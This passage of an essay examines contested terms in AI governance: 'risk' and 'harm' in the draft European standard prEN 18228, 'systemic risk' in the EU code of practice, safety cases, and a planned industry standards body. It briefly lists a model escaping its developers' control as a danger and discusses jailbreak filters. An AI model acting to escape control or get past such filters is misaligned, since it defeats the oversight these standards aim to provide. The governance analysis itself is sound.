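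The responsible committee, JTC 21, wrote its own European standard. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the draft, gives the scope in English as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The Slovenian summary on the same page gives a broader scope that includes risks to individuals, organisations, the market and society. This wording is probably left over from an earlier plan for the standard, and if so, it is rare public evidence of the argument. The drafters have kept a short annex on ISO 31000.

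JTC 21's work on the standards ran late. Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's progress, shows that the Commission moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026. It attributes the difficulties to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard. JRC adds that members often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. Neither source shows how much of the delay came from the argument about "risk".

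### Hazards to fundamental rights

JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards lists its planned publication date as 30 March 2027, so on that schedule it is still a draft in December 2026. The committee can change any of the wording, and a company that follows the draft is not yet presumed to have met the law.

The drafters take "hazard" and "risk" from Guide 51 and several other terms from documents about medical devices, so engineers in that field would recognise most of the vocabulary. But they have changed the definition of "harm" to include interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

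By "interference" the drafters mean impairing the protection that a right provides. Nobody has to lose anything by it, or even find out. In their example, someone looks at another person's private information without consent, which interferes with that person's privacy whether or not it costs them anything. The table applies the definitions to the syringe pump and to an invented product that lets managers search their employees' messages:

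| Term | Syringe pump | Message search |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A strong painkiller in a line that leads to a vein | A search function that reaches private messages |
| Hazardous situation | A patient is connected to the pump | An employee writes a private message on the company's system |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing | A manager reads the message without the employee's consent |
| Removing the hazard | Use a painkiller that can't stop a patient's breathing | Leave private messages out of the search |

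The engineering habit of removing a hazard rather than warning about it transfers well here. Excluding private messages is better than telling managers not to look at them, just as a harmless painkiller is better than a harmful one with a warning label.

Estimating the risk is harder. Engineers can ask how often an overdose happens because it is a failure. The product is working as intended when the manager runs the search, so the probability of harm may be close to 1, and the risk estimate depends almost entirely on severity. But severity is usually measured by injuries and deaths, and the message search may cause neither. The drafters sensibly note that severity needn't be a number, but this leaves two assessors free to grade the same search very differently.

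Defining an acceptable level of risk is harder still. The drafters distinguish *absolute* rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from *qualified* rights, which others may interfere with if they meet certain legal conditions. A lawyer might say that no risk to an absolute right can be acceptable. An engineer could answer that tolerating a tiny chance of a violation isn't the same as permitting one, since no useful system reduces every chance to zero. That reply is weaker when the right is qualified, because the lawyer then wants to know whether the company has met the legal conditions for interfering, and a low probability doesn't show that it has. The drafters are evidently aware of the problem, since part of an annex covers how to set acceptability criteria for interference with rights.

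The drafters define acceptable risk, as Guide 51 does, by the current values of society. But they specify no levels, and each company must set its own criteria. They describe consultation as useful and allow "proxies", such as charities and lawyers, to represent the people likely to be affected, but the company still makes the decision.

Gornet (2025), who interviewed JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis, reports in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the committee's technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver on time. She argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their documents general, so they repeat the principles they were supposed to make precise.

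Gornet finished updating the thesis in March 2025, more than a year before prEN 18228 went out for comment, and she most directly criticises a different standard, on trustworthiness. Still, prEN 18228 fits her description because it demands criteria without setting levels. The drafters could point out that ISO 14971, the main risk standard for medical devices, also leaves the levels to the manufacturer. But a pump manufacturer can look at decades of hospital practice to see what people accept, while the maker of the message search has much less precedent to consult.

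If an engineer and a rights lawyer had to avoid the words "hazard", "harm" and "risk", they could agree that managers shouldn't read private messages and that the search should exclude those messages. But a better definition of "hazard" wouldn't settle their differences over a system that accidentally exposes one message in a million. The engineer would ask whether that rate is low enough, while the lawyer would ask who allowed the company to decide.

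### "State of the art" and other traps in the draft

Some terms in prEN 18228 could cause misunderstandings that nobody has yet documented. To AI researchers, "state of the art" usually means the best result achieved so far. JRC leans towards this sense when it asks standards writers to consider "state-of-the-art AI techniques", reasoning that methods now move very quickly from laboratories to products. prEN 18228 instead defines the phrase as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, and adds that this doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage.

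The difference could affect which safeguards a product has. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new filter in March that lets through a tenth as many jailbreaks as the usual one, and in June a company announces that its product reflects the state of the art. A researcher may assume that the product has the new filter, while the company means that it has the usual one. Replacing "state of the art" with "generally accepted good practice" would end the misunderstanding. People could then discuss the more useful question of whether accepted practice is good enough.

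The drafters are more careful with "evaluation". They put testing and risk evaluation in separate chapters, so a reader is less likely to mistake a test result for a decision that a risk is acceptable. But their definition of testing, which comes from a software standard, includes the "evaluation of properties", so the document uses the word in two senses.

A note in the draft also gives two senses of "safety". The drafters explain that the word means the absence of unacceptable risk in product safety standards, but protection from harm in their document. A pump that injures one patient in a million might well be safe in the first sense. Whether it is safe in the second depends on how much protection is enough, which is still a question of acceptable risk, even though the new wording seemed to avoid it.

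The drafters are closer to frontier researchers on deliberate misuse than older engineering standards are. They note that foreseeable misuse can be intentional and that a cyber threat can itself be a hazard. A company following the draft couldn't exclude an attack on its product from its safety work just because the attack was deliberate.

### "Systemic risk" in the code of practice

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, although a high-risk product built on such a model still has to meet the standards. For the models themselves, the EU relies on a code of practice, which was under negotiation in early 2025. The code mainly covers "systemic risk", a term that the people closest to the work used in two different senses.

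Dobbe points out that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, also chaired the code's working group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Act reserves the phrase for significant risks from "high-impact capabilities", whereas in Bengio's report it means the risks that come with the widespread use of general-purpose AI. The categories overlap only in part:

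| Danger | Category in the *International AI Safety Report* | Could it be a systemic risk under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a pathogen with a model's help | Malicious use | Yes, if only very capable models give such help and the impact is large |
| A model escapes its developers' control | Malfunction | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Many people lose their jobs to AI | Systemic risk | Perhaps, if the losses result from those capabilities |
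| Developers infringe copyright | Systemic risk | Doubtful, because weak models can do this too |

Someone who knew only the report could therefore be surprised to find pathogens discussed under "systemic risk", and might expect the code to cover jobs and copyright in more detail than weapons. Dobbe doesn't report that any negotiator made this mistake, and Bengio was in a good position to prevent it. Listing the dangers instead of using the phrase would remove any confusion, though people could still disagree about whether the developer of a general-purpose model should have to assess its effects on employment.

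Dobbe's own recommendations for the code start from the limits of product safety standards, which he thinks concentrate on technical measures and can't deal with dangers that depend on how people and organisations use a system. He suggests the code as one place to set out what else authorities and companies will need to do. His model is system safety, which starts from what must not happen when the whole system is in use.

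That would change what a developer could mean by "acceptable". Under a frontier framework, a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable before anyone knows all its uses, which Dobbe's approach would rule out. The same problem affects a *safety margin*, the gap engineers leave between the load they expect and the load that would break something. An inspector can check the margin on a bridge designed for twice its expected traffic. A developer could act well before its model reaches a dangerous score on an eval, but it can't tell how much protection this gives without some idea of who will use the model and what for.

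JRC and Dobbe both want to start from harm to people, but they compare product safety with different things. JRC offers it as a reference for the new standards, in contrast to standards that protect a company's objectives. Dobbe considers it too narrow compared with an analysis of people and organisations as well as technology. They disagree less than they appear to, but they still disagree about whether a standard for products can ever deal with the surrounding organisation. The draft standard prEN 18228 goes some way towards Dobbe's position, because it ties risk to a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse and includes testing in real-world conditions.

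Dobbe published his recommendations on 5 February 2025 and said they might be used in the last stages of drafting. He didn't propose any wording for the code, so it would be hard to show whether his recommendations influenced it.

He also worries about who writes the rules. He cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the technology industry dominates the European standards bodies' work on AI. In his view, large companies would gain from a single standard that certified a general-purpose model for every use. People who want a word defined loosely may therefore already understand its stricter meaning.

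### A "single compelling safety case"

The best-documented misunderstanding among researchers concerns a British defence standard. Bowen and colleagues wrote that under the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case". They used this to argue that safety cases are not enough, because a developer could present one argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues quote the passage and reply that this is effectively a straw man.

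The misunderstanding may come from the word "single". A military system can have a single safety case, meaning one connected argument that its owners keep up to date until the system leaves service. Bowen and colleagues seem to mean an argument that has to succeed only once. The word "case" makes it easier to think of a safety case this way, because legal cases usually end once they are won.

Feakins and colleagues are probably right about how the Ministry works, and they cite its documents on managing equipment through its life. But these documents don't show what the 1997 standards required, and Feakins and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from the 2007 standard, by which time the wording may have changed. A passage from the 1997 text would be better evidence for either side than anything they quote.

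Neither group wants a developer to choose the more favorable of two test results and stop there. If both groups described the work they expect instead of calling it a safety case, they would have little left to dispute except the historical question about the 1997 text. The misunderstanding could still do harm, because a reader who trusts Bowen and colleagues' account might reject a method because they think it allows something that its military users don't allow.

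### How the "risk case" reached an international report

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the suggestion that reviewers should consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Clymer and colleagues made it briefly in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report* then cited it. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities had already examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, not accompany it.

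If this history is right, an idea that engineers had rejected reached an international readership without any mention of the rejection. That is a fair criticism of the scholarship. Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer and colleagues gave the idea little space, and officials who read about it in the later report would have had even less reason to look into its history.

The engineers' verdict applies less clearly to the new proposal. A document that replaces a safety case has to serve the same purpose, perhaps with more attention to danger. A document that reviewers read alongside a safety case is useful only if it adds something, most obviously the argument that the system is *not* safe. OpenAI's plan for a dissenting report on each training run has this purpose. The Ministry could have had good reasons to reject a replacement without objecting to a second opinion.

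The critics may therefore have misunderstood something themselves, by treating two proposals as one because they share a name. Checking this would require comparing the Ministry's reasons with what Clymer and colleagues proposed. If the Ministry thought that arguing from danger produces worse analysis, its rejection counts against both proposals. If it saw no need to replace a method that people already understood, the rejection has little bearing on Clymer and colleagues' proposal. Either way, "opposing review" would have been a safer name than "risk case", because it wouldn't have suggested that the idea had an established history in engineering or a record of failure.

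Feakins and colleagues also criticise the phrase "national security safety case". They think it would surprise safety engineers, who have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, especially in defence. This objection is mainly about the name. An argument that a model won't help an enemy may be worth writing whatever people call it, but an official who sees "safety case" in the title might send it to a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

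Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn the arguments in safety cases into "hard standards". Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and each company argues that its own system meets it. Fixed rules would remove that flexibility. The two groups would still disagree if they used the same vocabulary, because they want regulators to do different things. Both approaches have weaknesses. A company can satisfy a fixed rule while missing a danger that the rule's writers never imagined, and a company that writes its own argument may persuade an inspector who knows less about the system than it does.

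European officials have to choose between these approaches too. The JRC wants standards for the AI Act to state clear requirements that assessors can check, and warns that guidance alone can't give a company the presumption of conformity. But it also accepts that no general standard can prescribe the right measures for every AI system. The draft standard prEN 18228 sets fixed steps but lets companies choose their own limits. An engineer used to goal-setting regulation might find these steps too rigid, while critics of the industry might object that the limits are too lax.

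### A standards body for frontier AI

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a body to set common standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with others on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

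Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats the report without independently verifying it. The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the planned body would have no such supervisor. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Stan found no account of how the body would enforce its standards.

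More is known about the proposed AI safety organisation's intended work than about its terms. The fullest account is second-hand, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance plans for an AI safety organisation"). The organisation would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself. Some wanted it to add to the tests done by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

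The most important undefined term is "frontier model". According to 李, the body would write the criteria for which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-model developers, who might have little say in the standards. Banning the word "frontier" wouldn't help them, because the companies would still have to decide whose models to test and at what level of ability, and any choice would burden some of their competitors more than others.

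The word "standard" could also mislead people. A safety engineer is likely to think of a document like prEN 18228. The presentation to the Council of the EU describes a process with participants from more than 20 countries, including consumer groups, researchers and small businesses, and a public consultation before adoption. A reader who assumed that the new body's standards had been through a similar process would trust them too much. In practice, the contrast is less sharp. Gornet found that large multinationals are over-represented in the European bodies, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part.

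李 also had to translate "safety and security" into Chinese, and used *anquan* for "safety" and *anbao* for "security", the pair Zhao recommends for technical writing. This suggests that ordinary readers can follow the usage, though one news article doesn't show that it is spreading.

By early December 2026, no established news outlet appeared to have reported the body's launch. Its founders could still avoid some of the trouble JTC 21 had with "risk" by deciding, before writing any tests, whether their standards are meant to limit harm to the public or to record what their members have agreed to do.
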